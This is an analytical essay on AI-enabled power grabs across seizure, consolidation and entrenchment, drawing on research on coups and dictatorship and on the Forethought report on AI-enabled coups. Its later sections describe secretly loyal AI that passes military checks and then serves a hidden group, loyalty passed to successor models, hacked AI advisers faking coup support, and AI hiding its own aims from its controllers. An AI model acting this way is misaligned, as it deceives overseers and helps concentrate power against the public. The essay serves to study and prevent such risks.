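# Seizing, consolidating and permanently entrenching power with AI: three phases of a power grab

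## What do seizure, consolidation and entrenchment mean, and why treat them as three problems?

An AI-enabled power grab is an attempt by one person or a small group to use artificial intelligence to gain unchecked control of a state or the world. Political scientists have long studied how dictators gain and lose power. More recently, people who study the long-term effects of AI have asked whether machines could replace the soldiers, police and officials on whom past rulers depended, and whether anyone could then remove a ruler who no longer needed these people.

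Anyone attempting a power grab faces three problems, and solving one does not solve the next. In seizure, a group takes control it did not legitimately hold, by force, fraud or the removal of legal limits. In consolidation, the new ruler secures that control against the allies, opponents and foreign powers that could still end it. In entrenchment, the ruler makes control so durable that no foreseeable event would end it.

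| Phase | What the power holder must achieve | Who or what can stop it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Control of the government | The incumbents, loyal troops, courts, crowds, staff who refuse orders | The old authorities have stopped ruling and the group rules instead |
| Consolidation | Safety from everyone who could still reverse the seizure | The ruler's own allies, organised opponents, foreign states | No rival can mount an attempt with a real chance |
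| Entrenchment | Durability across generations and changes of circumstance | The ruler's death, a successor's change of mind, new technology, a rising foreign power | No foreseeable event would end the control |

Only seizure is easy to identify, because historians can usually date it. Consolidation is a matter of degree, since a ruler can be safe from the army but still vulnerable to a neighbouring state. Calling a regime entrenched is a forecast, because even one that has lasted sixty years may fall to an event it has not yet faced.

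### An invented case

Suppose that the deputy defence minister of a mid-sized country and eleven colleagues control the AI system that directs the drones guarding the capital. One night they use the drones to surround parliament and the state broadcaster, they imprison the cabinet, and the minister announces a provisional government. The rest of the army is many times larger, but each commander waits to see what the others will do. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, mentions several similar historical cases, in which a few battalions took power by persuading other forces to stay out of it. A week later the minister is still in the palace, so the seizure has worked.

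Very little else has. Two generals in the provinces command divisions that took no part and owe the minister nothing. The police chief who opened the gates wants the interior ministry now and the presidency later. Officials hired by the old government still run the courts and the tax office. A neighbouring state has moved troops to the border, and the main foreign creditor has frozen the country's reserves. Any of these could bring the minister down within the year. Over the next six years, the minister retires one general and jails the other, sends the police chief abroad as an ambassador, replaces most human units with machines that obey only the palace, and buys off the neighbour with a port. By then, nobody inside or outside the country can mount a serious challenge.

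Thirty-four years after that night in March, the minister, now president and eighty-one years old, has a stroke. Two children and the head of security each hold part of the authority to command the machines, and none of them accepts the others' claims. If the regime breaks up in the fight that follows, it was never entrenched, however safe it looked the year before, because the death of an eighty-one-year-old is highly foreseeable. An entrenched regime would have settled decades earlier who or what would command the machines next, in a way that held even if the successor disliked it.

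Real regimes have stopped at each of these points. The Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days before their coup failed. Other plotters took power smoothly but had hardly thought about what to do next. *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, notes that historians of the Iraqi coup of 1968 and the Sudanese coup of 1958 found few signs of any plan for governing, and that the Mauritanian officers who quickly seized power in August 2008 had not properly worked out who would sit on the new ruling council. The book adds that the courts, the police and the bureaucracy often stay in the hands of people who served the previous rulers. A group that has seized the top offices may therefore control little else for some time.

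Passing power to a successor has preserved some regimes but not others. After the assassination of Anwar Sadat in Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, from Sadat's own inner circle, took his place and the regime survived. In Iran, Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy in 1925 and his son succeeded him, but the revolution of 1979 overthrew it. Consolidating power can also make it harder to entrench. A ruler's obvious way to become safe from allies is to strip them of power, but Geddes and colleagues find that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands is especially likely to throw the regime into crisis.

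### Coups, self-coups and lawful routes

The most familiar form of seizure is the coup. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared the definitions in fourteen earlier studies and defined a coup as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the chief executive, with or without violence. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary" and still use as they update their data. They considered a stricter test that would require the plotters to install a government of their own choosing, but rejected it because it depends on knowing what the plotters wanted. The officers who took over Mauritania in 2005, for example, later held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

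Holding power for seven days is a sensible test of seizure, but it doesn't measure what happens afterwards. A count of successful coups therefore doesn't show how many coup leaders went on to rule securely, or for how long.

A self-coup is a seizure of power by someone already in office who removes the legal limits on that office. Powell and Thyne do not count these as coups, because a leader who grabs more power has not unseated anyone, and they discarded 52 such events from the older lists. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Chin and Wright, in an Asia Times article on the attempted self-coup in South Korea in December 2024, count 46 by democratically elected leaders since 1945. Estimating the danger of AI-enabled seizure from coup data alone therefore leaves out incumbents, who start with the most authority over the state's machines.

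Some governments don't need to seize power. When Evo Morales of Bolivia got past his term limits in 2017 with the courts' approval, Chin and Wright did not count it as a coup because the procedure was constitutional, though they acknowledge that such a step may damage democracy. An elected government can consolidate power through a series of legal steps, none of them a seizure, such as appointing loyal commanders, depriving its rivals of money and putting its own AI systems into the ministries.

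The phases can even occur in reverse order. Kenneth Kaunda's party in Zambia won a fair election in 1964. Until 1967 Kaunda alone chose the members of the party's executive committee, and as Geddes and colleagues observe, a leadership group cannot limit a ruler who picks its members. In 1967 the party used intimidation and violence to secure by-elections, and it later banned its rivals and held power until 1991. On the definitions above, the violence of 1967 belongs to seizure, because force removed a legal limit. But Kaunda had already partly consolidated power over his own colleagues while he still held office lawfully.

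Entrenchment could happen without seizure or consolidation first, though real examples are hard to find. For example, a stable, popular government with no dangerous enemies could hand the enforcement of its constitution to AI systems and forbid anyone, including later majorities, to change the systems' instructions. Nobody would have seized power, and there would have been hardly anyone to consolidate against, but the outcome could be as permanent as anything a dictator might attempt.

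### Four more terms

Every ruler in these examples depends on a ruling coalition, meaning the officers, officials and other insiders whose support the ruler needs and who could remove the ruler. Geddes and colleagues describe inner circles whose members all want the regime to survive but compete with one another, and with the dictator, for power and resources. After a military coup, many officers command armed troops, and a leader who stops consulting them may have to face those troops. Consolidation consists largely of ending this dependence or learning to live with it.

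The hazard rate is the chance that a ruler or regime still in power at the start of a given period will lose power during it. It helps show how consolidation differs from entrenchment. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 1 percent a year, a regime is very secure by ordinary standards, with about a 60 percent chance of lasting another fifty years, but its chance of lasting five hundred is below 1 percent. A ruler can therefore fully consolidate power and still have almost no prospect of keeping it permanently. Rule that lasts indefinitely requires a hazard rate that falls close to zero and stays there.

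Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can. Lock-in is an event after which some feature of society has far fewer likely long-run outcomes.

As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that was found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The stronger claims in the debate about power grabs concern systems more capable than today's. For example, 80,000 Hours considers a small group taking over a government without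 human helpers, using an AI workforce that could replace the people a state depends on.

### A precedent in the study of dictatorship

The division into phases predates its application to AI. *How Dictatorships Work* has four parts: initiation, elite consolidation, ruling society, and survival and breakdown. The part on initiation covers whom the plotters oust, how they do it, and what happens immediately afterward. Elite consolidation is about the bargaining between the new dictator and the inner circle, including personalization, in which the dictator gains power at the expense of the ruling coalition. The part on ruling society covers the parties, legislatures, elections and security agencies through which the regime gathers information and controls the population. The last part covers why dictatorships fall.

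Seizure and consolidation have close counterparts, with consolidation covering the second part and much of the third, but entrenchment has none. The many regimes since the Second World War made it possible to study why some lasted longer than others, but none of them was permanent. Claims about entrenchment must therefore rely much more on theory than claims about the other two phases.

Their work also gives a reason not to separate the phases too cleanly. Its central idea is that the traits of the "seizure group", the plotters and their organised supporters, carry over into the regime they found. Officers bring a chain of command and usually make their highest-ranking member dictator, while parties with a history of fighting elections bring skill in bargaining and in buying support. If this is right, the same should hold for a group whose main asset is control of AI. So although the phases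 pose different problems, a group may be able to use the same resources in all three.

Political scientists have been misled by grouping distinct events together. Geddes and colleagues retested the claimed link between income inequality and coups and found that the earlier results depended on pooling coups that only replace the leader with coups that change the regime. When they separated the two, middling inequality was associated with leader-replacing coups in existing dictatorships but not with coups that establish new ones. In an earlier article, *New Data Set* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz distinguished the survival of a leader, of a regime and of autocracy itself. In Iran, for example, the regime changed in 1979 but autocracy continued. Researchers who treat every change of leader as the end of a regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent, and those who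 count only democratisation as an ending overestimate their survival by 100 percent. "Permanent control" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean a permanent ruler, a permanent ruling group or just the permanent absence of democracy.

### What depends on the separation

One reason to separate the three phases is that doing so changes the estimated likelihood of permanent control. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance that a group seizes a major state with AI, a 50 percent chance that it then consolidates power, and a 20 percent chance that a consolidated regime entrenches itself. The chance of permanent control by this route is 1 percent, a tenth of the estimate from treating every seizure as permanent. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that a lawful government reaches equally secure control without any seizure, with the same 20 percent chance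 of entrenchment after that. This adds 2 percentage points, so most of the danger now comes from a route that a model of coups leaves out.

So splitting the problem can push the estimate down or up. The figures for the later phases have to be the chances of success given that a group has just seized power with AI, and these may be far higher than the record of ordinary coup leaders would suggest. If so, multiplying historical averages together would underestimate the risk.

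80,000 Hours recognises the gap between the phases. It notes that a group that seizes one institution may still be far from controlling all the important decisions, since no single institution makes them all today, not even the most powerful government. It also gives three reasons why AI-backed rule could be hard to reverse, and each concerns a different threat to the ruler. Automated economies and armies would make strikes and uprisings ineffective. A government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death. A single world power would have no foreign enemies. A ruler might have only the first of these advantages, as the invented president does. No strike could have dislodged the president's regime in its thirty-fourth year, but it still had neighbours and no heir.

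Distinguishing the three problems also matters for deciding where to intervene. A rule that the capital's drones must answer to more than one ministry would have stopped the deputy minister in March. By April it was too late for that rule to help, and the outcome depended on whether the two generals could reach each other and whether the creditor kept the reserves frozen. Neither kind of measure works against the popular government that writes its constitution into machines, because no one broke a rule and no one wants to resist. The only safeguard in that case is a limit, set beforehand, on what a lawful majority may make irreversible.

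## How often, and when, have rulers who seized power lost it again?

Most dictators since the Second World War have lasted only a few years, and those who were forced out usually fell to their own colleagues. The standard count, by the political scientist Milan Svolik in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), lists 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Non-constitutional means here include every exit except natural deaths and regular procedures such as elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern, 2016), a doctoral dissertation that reanalyses Svolik's data, reports that these leaders were roughly two thirds of all the dictators who served in those years.

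Svolik could establish how 303 of the 316 rulers fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20 and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, whether party colleagues replaced the ruler, as with Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, or officers ousted him, as with Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966.

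If anything, the figure for insiders is too low. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania is counted as a victim of the crowds of December 1989, but he fell when the army refused to go on using force against them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) argue in *After Putin* that once protesters fill the streets against a long-serving ruler, the security forces usually decide the outcome, by standing aside or by removing the ruler themselves.

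McGovern reports that the median dictator in Svolik's data served 3.5 years and the mean was 7.2 years. The mean is higher because of a few very long tenures, such as Fidel Castro's fifty years and Muammar Qaddafi's forty-two. Only about one in ten dictators lasted twenty years.

These figures mix rulers who seized power with rulers who inherited it or rose through a party. A rougher figure for seizures alone comes from *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024), which uses Archigos, a data set of the world's political leaders. Of the 308 leaders who entered office irregularly between 1945 and 2015, 158 (51 percent) also left irregularly, compared with 14.5 percent of those who entered by regular means. The comparison makes regular entry look somewhat safer than it is, because it includes democracies, where elections remove leaders before anyone needs to use force.

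Goemans and Marinov (2011) found in *Electoral Reversals* that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 put a leader durably in power, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. They attribute the change to international pressure, and the countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold elections after a coup. A plotter in a rich state with its own AI industry would presumably feel little of that pressure, so the pre-1990 record may be the better guide to whether such a plotter would keep power.

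### Why long-serving rulers are safer

A ruler's risk of leaving office is highest at the start. McGovern followed 149 dictators who took office in 1990 or later, with data up to 2014. Forty left within a year. For the rest, the risk fell steadily until about the fourteenth year and then rose, mostly because of age and illness. Only seven leaders left office after fourteen years or more, four through death or ill health, so the evidence for the late rise comes from very few cases. Svolik's longer series shows a similar pattern.

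Coups account for a smaller share of falls from power the longer a leader has ruled. McGovern, citing Svolik's figures, reports that coups removed 78 percent of the leaders who lost power in their first five years. The share was 74 percent in years six to ten, 52 percent in years eleven to fifteen, and 12 percent for those who lasted twenty-five to thirty years. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 181 leaders of non-monarchic dictatorships between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31 percent died in office, revolts ousted 24 percent and coups ousted 10 percent. Among long-serving rulers who had also concentrated power in their own hands, 40 percent died in office.

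The falling hazard rate may reflect consolidation, with each year in office letting the ruler weaken a few more rivals, as happens in a theoretical model by Svolik. But the rate would also fall if no ruler ever became safer, because the rulers most at risk tend to be removed first. Suppose half of all new dictators face a 30 percent chance of removal every year, the other half face 5 percent, and these chances never change. The average hazard in the first year is 17.5 percent. After five years most of the high-risk rulers have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 9.5 percent. After ten years it is about 6 percent.

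McGovern raises a related complaint about Svolik's test, which uses time in office as a stand-in for power over allies and so comes close to explaining long tenure by long tenure. The shift from coups to natural deaths doesn't settle the question either, because the same shift would appear if the rulers most vulnerable to coups were removed early. Probably both happen: rulers gain power over their allies with time, and the vulnerable ones are removed early. The balance between the two matters for forecasts. If early removal explains most of the shift, a group that has just seized power with AI gains little by surviving its first years, and its prospects depend on what kind of ruler it was from the start.

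### Do coup leaders fare worse than self-coup leaders?

One would expect a leader who carries out a self-coup to keep power longer than a coup leader, because he already commands the ministries and has often kept some appearance of legality, while a coup leader has to build a government among armed colleagues. The most direct test is a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, Zhu (2024), *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. Zhu counts 83 attempts by incumbents between 1945 and 2023 to stay beyond their constitutional term by extra-constitutional means, 64 of them successful. This class is narrower than Goldsmith's 147 self-coups because it leaves out leaders who removed other limits on their office without extending their time in it.

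The raw averages fit the expectation. Among leaders who lasted at least 180 days, self-coup leaders stayed in power for an average of about 9.4 years and coup leaders for about 6.6. Zhu counts a self-coup leader's time from the day the lawful term would have ended, which excludes the years served legitimately.

Averages ignore the fact that the two kinds of leader govern different kinds of country. Zhu therefore uses a Cox model, the usual tool for such data, which writes each leader's hazard as a baseline common to all leaders multiplied by a factor for each characteristic:

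*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

*h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard after *t* years in office, the *x*'s are characteristics such as national income or type of regime, and exp(*β*) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means twice the risk of being forced out at any given moment, other things equal. Leaders who die, retire or lose an election drop out of the calculation at that point and don't count as forced out. Zhu ran the model twice, once with each country's conditions fixed when the leader took over and once with them updated over time.

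| Type of leader | Leaders | Forced out | Hazard ratio, conditions fixed at entry | Hazard ratio, conditions updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular entry | 1,506 | 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-coup | 58 | 20 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Coup | 152 | 75 | 1.77 | 1.26 |

In the first version, coup leaders face a clearly higher risk of removal than leaders who took office by regular means. In the second, which Zhu prefers, the risk does not differ significantly between any two of the three groups: coup leaders, self-coup leaders and leaders who took office by regular means. Regime type matters much more. Leaders of military regimes face 3.17 times the risk of removal that leaders of dominant-party regimes do, and personalist rulers face 1.78 times that risk.

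A June 2024 draft of the same work reached the opposite conclusion. Zhu reported then that coup leaders were 2.42 times as likely to be ousted as self-coup leaders, using a model that did not control for regime type. The introduction to the thesis chapter still describes that result, but the chapter's tables and abstract do not support it.

The new result does not prove that the route to power is unimportant. It rests on twenty ousted self-coup leaders. Given Zhu's standard errors, the true risk for coup leaders could be anywhere from about 10 percent lower to about 75 percent higher than for regular entrants. Coups also often create military regimes, so holding regime type constant removes part of the coup's effect, much as a study of smoking would find little harm if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs. Finally, the 180-day rule excludes plotters who seized power but immediately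 failed to consolidate it. Zhu excludes them because they never established their authority, which is reasonable for a study of established leaders but removes the failures that matter most here.

*Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer* (Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt, 2021) examined 3,409 leaders from 1875 to 2015 and found that those who removed constitutional term limits had a risk of removal more than 40 percent lower than those who did not. Part of that difference comes from which leaders get as far as removing the limits. The study records each leader once, not year by year, and a leader must survive for a while before rewriting a constitution, so leaders who fall early are counted in the comparison group. The leaders who succeeded in removing limits were also probably stronger to begin with. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite work by Kristin McKie, which found that about a third of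 leaders who reached the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get round the limit, and about half of those failed.

Sudduth, in *Replication Data for: The Rise Predicts the Fall*, describes evidence that some irregular ways of taking power protect a leader from later removal by force. This happens when a strong and loyal coalition overthrows the entire regime along with its leader, which shows potential rivals how strong the coalition is. A group that replaced a government's whole apparatus with its own AI systems might be protected in this way, whereas a deputy who removed only the minister above him would not be.

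### Myanmar since 2021

In Myanmar, the army seized power quickly but went years without fully consolidating it. On 1 February 2021 it detained Aung San Suu Kyi and other leaders of the elected government and declared a one-year state of emergency. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so by their test this one had succeeded before mid-February.

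Strikes and mass protests followed, and after soldiers fired on the crowds, many opponents took up arms, some alongside ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. Zhu notes in a draft that the junta repeatedly extended the emergency past the promised date. Its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, kept control of the ruling coalition through 2025. But in 2024 the army lost Lashio, the seat of one of its regional commands, and it recovered the city the next year only after China pressured the rebels who held it. The junta began holding elections in December 2025 but could not hold them in large parts of the country.

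Nearly five years after the seizure, the generals had contained the threat from colleagues, which brings down most dictators, but had not defeated their armed opponents or freed themselves from a neighbour's influence. Statistics on leaders' tenure would not show this, because they record only that the ruler was still in power. The balance may have shifted during 2026.

### Regimes that outlast their rulers

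A regime often survives its ruler's fall, and the regime is itself distinct from the values it enforces. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter of those leadership changes led to democracy. On average, leaders were ousted after about seven years, and regimes lasted about twice as long.

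Geddes and colleagues also give yearly failure rates, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, which differ greatly by regime type. Military regimes fail at about 13 percent a year, so they have roughly even odds of falling within five years. In personalist dictatorships, the rates for leader and regime are close together because the regime consists of little besides the leader. Monarchies have the lowest rates, with rulers losing power at about 5 percent a year and regimes falling at about 2 percent. Even at a constant 2 percent a year, only 13 percent of monarchies would remain after a century.

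Death is the one threat that no ruler has so far been able to remove, but dictatorships survive a ruler's death better than many observers expect. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) argue in *When Dictators Die* that a death in office, unlike most changes of leader, does not open the way to a change of regime. They studied all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They report in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* that the regime was intact a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent, compared with 43 and 32 percent after all other kinds of exit. Coups took place in the year of the death in 6 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent when rulers left in other ways.

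Their explanation is that a natural death isn't a political act. Rulers who die naturally in office have served sixteen years on average. They leave behind people who chose to support them and want to keep their privileges, and who therefore have good reason to agree on a successor quickly. Uzbekistan's elite did this in 2016, when Islam Karimov died after a quarter of a century in power.

The gap between 87 and 43 percent shouldn't be attributed to the ruler's death itself, because the other exits include coups and revolts by people who often meant to end the regime. Rulers who lived long enough to die in office had mostly dealt with such people already. Personalized regimes were also more likely to collapse after the ruler died. Where the ruler had governed without a strong party or military institution, the regime collapsed in 22 percent of cases, against 6 percent where such institutions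 existed. That fits what Geddes and colleagues found about such rulers, though even their regimes usually survive.

An 87 percent chance of surviving a ruler's natural death is low for a regime that hopes to last indefinitely. If a ruler died naturally every thirty years and the regime had the same chance of surviving each time, it would have about a 25 percent chance of getting through ten successions, or 300 years, before counting any other danger.

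Arranging the succession in advance doesn't reliably protect a ruler. Nursultan Nazarbayev ruled Kazakhstan for twenty-nine years, handed the presidency to a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019, and kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. During the protests of January 2022, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his allies. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him. Most dictators avoid naming an heir for this reason. Retirement is unattractive too, as 69 percent of ousted personalist rulers were exiled, imprisoned or killed, according to Geddes and colleagues.

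### Limits of the record

None of these rulers governed a state that could run without people. The 205 whom insiders removed all depended on officers, officials or party colleagues, and so did those who survived. Because the cases don't differ in this respect, statistical comparisons between them can't show what would happen to a ruler without that dependence. The countries in the data are also an odd sample for studying power grabs with AI. In the list of coup attempts since 1950 that Zhu's draft uses, eleven countries, including Bolivia, Sudan, Haiti and Burundi, account for 154 of the 491 attempts, and none of the eleven is a leading technological power.

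The record is also too short to say much about permanence. A regime that has lasted sixty years without a break could still have an annual risk of losing power as high as 5 percent, because about one in twenty regimes with that risk would last sixty years by luck. Showing with the same confidence that some class of regimes has an annual risk below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years of combined rule without a failure. The whole data set of Geddes and colleagues contains 4,587 country-years of autocracy, with failures throughout, and an AI-backed regime would start with no track record.

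## What does AI change about taking power?

A coup usually starts with a small part of the army and succeeds if the rest, which could stop it, does not intervene. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, cites both cases to show how little force a takeover can need. It gives the most detailed account so far of how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Much of it concerns ways to get around the people who could stop a coup.

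### Why officers join coups they dislike

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly join whichever side they expect to win, because few want to fire on their own army and backing the loser is dangerous. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle won by the more skilful side, or as a kind of election among officers won by the more popular side. Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said that their politics had little to do with their choice, according to the historian Danny Orbach in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017).

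Singh models this as a coordination game, in which each player wants above all to end up on the same side as the others. In an example with invented payoffs, two generals must each back the coup or the government without knowing what the other will do. If they choose opposite sides, their troops fight and each general gets 0. If both back the government, the loyal general gets 2 and the discontented one gets 1. If both back the coup, these payoffs are reversed. Let *p* be the loyal general's estimate of the chance that the other will back the coup. For the loyal general, joining the coup is then worth *p* on average and backing the government is worth 2(1 − *p*), so the loyal general joins the coup whenever *p* is above two thirds. The plotters can therefore win support by raising *p*, without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

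This is why plotters seize the radio station early, and why Singh thinks they should announce that the coup has already won instead of arguing that it is justified. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson described another common tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Each commander suspects that the others have agreed, so nobody objects. A majority that prefers the old government can give way to a minority because its members can't safely find out that they are a majority.

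A coup can also fail because people expect it to, even if its leaders have most of the guns. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 commanded much more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

Singh's critics think he leaves out too much. Seven of his eight case studies are Ghanaian, and Orbach points to coups outside his sample in which ideology mattered. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers had begun to consider joining the rebels when the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt, and men who believed he was divine could not refuse. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the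 tanks. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that a Ghanaian attempt in 1967 collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, who had controlled the messaging.

Some of this fits the theory better than it seems to, because ideology also shapes what officers expect of one another. In July 1944, according to Orbach, both Hitler's opponents and his defenders assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. The officers of 1967 are harder to reconcile with the theory. A plotter apparently faces both people who are waiting to see who wins and a smaller number who will resist no matter who they expect to win.

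### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. They stress that the systems of April 2025 fell far short of this. They estimate that a leading company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if such AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. They identify three things that would then make coups more likely.

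One change is an AI workforce openly loyal to the leader of an institution. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can argue that military machines should obey the commander-in-chief, because weapons have always been under that person's control. Under pressure from a foreign rival, the army might deploy machines that follow both the law and the head of state, without clear instructions about which takes priority. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning a coup, partly because it is hard to specify what a machine should do when the authorities disagree about what is legal.

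Another is secret loyalty, where an AI system does its official job but has a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Davidson and colleagues thought this would be very difficult to achieve unnoticed with the AI of 2025. They worry about a later stage, when AI does most of the work of building new AI and few people watch the process. One secretly loyal generation could then pass its loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that an army buys without knowing about it.

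The last is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. The cost of building leading systems keeps rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and the first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead in an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI does the work of improving AI. Access could also narrow within a project, as AI replaces the researchers who now use the best models and leaves only a few executives or officials in control. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and warn that power could build up there undetected.

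These factors lead to a takeover by five main routes.

| Route | Main risk factor | How the takeover happens | Must the army already use autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Open loyalty to a leader | A head of state or commander orders the machines to carry out the coup | Yes |
| Hidden loyalty in weapons | Secret loyalty | Machines pass the army's checks, then act for someone outside the chain of command | Yes |
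| Hacking | Exclusive access | Attackers disable some of the army's machines and take control of others | Yes |
| Secret build-up | Exclusive access | A leader or company designs and manufactures its own force before anyone can react | No |
| Conventional coup or gradual removal of legal limits | Exclusive access, open loyalty | AI plans strategy, sways voters or officers, and replaces officials who would refuse orders | No |

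A plotter who turned the army's own machines would face a different coordination problem. Davidson told Filan that 10 percent of the machines could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Human officers stand aside because they are guessing about one another, whereas machines would do so because someone had built them that way. A general who sounds out a colleague may be talking to an informer, but a plotter with good enough access to the machines might be able to check beforehand whether they would stand aside. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup would be much less risky for anyone who could reliably tell which AI systems would support it.

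A conventional coup leaves the officers in place and tries to change their expectations. In one of the report's hypothetical cases, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad military support. The message plays the same role as the radio broadcast in Singh's account, but each listener hears it from a trusted adviser.

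### Presidents and chief executives

Davidson and colleagues name the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A chief executive has the best AI by default, but would have to hide any secret loyalty from employees, auditors and the army, perhaps for years. A president, by contrast, can work in the open and claim a legal right to each step. Davidson told Filan that a real automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems, and that bringing them all under one company's control might be impossible.

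Filan also argued that an AI able to hide its loyalty to the chief executive from everyone else might be hiding a different loyalty from the chief executive. Someone who was 95 percent sure of the AI would still run a 5 percent risk of handing power to an AI with its own aims. Davidson replied that a company could keep some of its tests out of the AI's training and so have good evidence about it, but conceded that a leader worried about this would hesitate to spread the AI as quickly as a coup requires. That hesitation would hinder a coup only if the people running AI companies do worry, and Davidson's starting assumption was that they would deploy their systems widely anyway.

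When Filan asked about the United States, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 percent and called the number "very made up". Davidson reasoned that two of the necessary steps might each have about a 40 percent chance, which multiplies to 16 percent, then wondered whether the true figure should be higher, since a president and a company offer separate routes. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign of how seriously Davidson takes the danger.

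### Which arguments are about taking power?

Hacking an army's machines, hiding a loyalty in them and building a rival force in secret are ways to overcome a government that is still in charge, so they belong to seizure. Open loyalty is harder to classify. Part of the argument is that machines would replace soldiers who would have refused to surround parliament, which is about seizure. But Davidson and colleagues introduce the argument with the claim that even dictators rely on others to maintain their power, and they cite Svolik, whose examples are rulers removed from office by their own colleagues. Those removals are a reason to think that loyal machines would make a ruler safer, but they are much weaker evidence that the machines would help anyone become a ruler.

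Several of the other arguments also concern holding power. Automated workers would make strikes ineffective, cheap AI labour would let the state watch far more people, and a new ruler could replace even the allies who helped with the coup. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, as in many states that depend on oil revenue.

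An elected leader may do these things before seizing power, since they weaken everyone who could object. Davidson's main example of a self-coup is Venezuela. Hugo Chávez's attempted military coup had wide support but failed, in Singh's view because the plotters garbled their message. He was later elected president, and by 2020 most observers considered the country authoritarian. Davidson and colleagues note that an existing autocrat could use the same techniques to consolidate power.

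Davidson and colleagues say little about what follows a successful coup. Their introduction makes three short points about it: the new ruler could do without human allies, a coup in the leading AI country might lead to control of the rest of the world, and AI could preserve the ruler's goals far into the future. Footnotes add some possible mechanisms. All five of the report's fictional coups end at about the moment of takeover. In one, the head of a national AI project surrounds the White House with combat robots and declares himself head of state while the generals "watch helplessly". The scenario doesn't cover what happens to the generals or how other nuclear powers respond. Most of the proposed safeguards are also meant to prevent a takeover. This focus is reasonable for a report on coups, but it means the report offers only weak support for any claim that such a coup would be permanent.

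### Rival AI, slow armies and other countries

Courts, legislatures and competing companies would have AI too, and might use it to stop a coup. Davidson replied to Filan that plotters with exclusive access would have better AI than their opponents. And if the army's robots openly answered to the president, an opponent's AI would have no authority over them, even if it were just as clever. This is convincing for robots, but where human officers still matter, a fast and credible denial could dispel the impression that the coup has succeeded, as Erdoğan's phone call helped to do.

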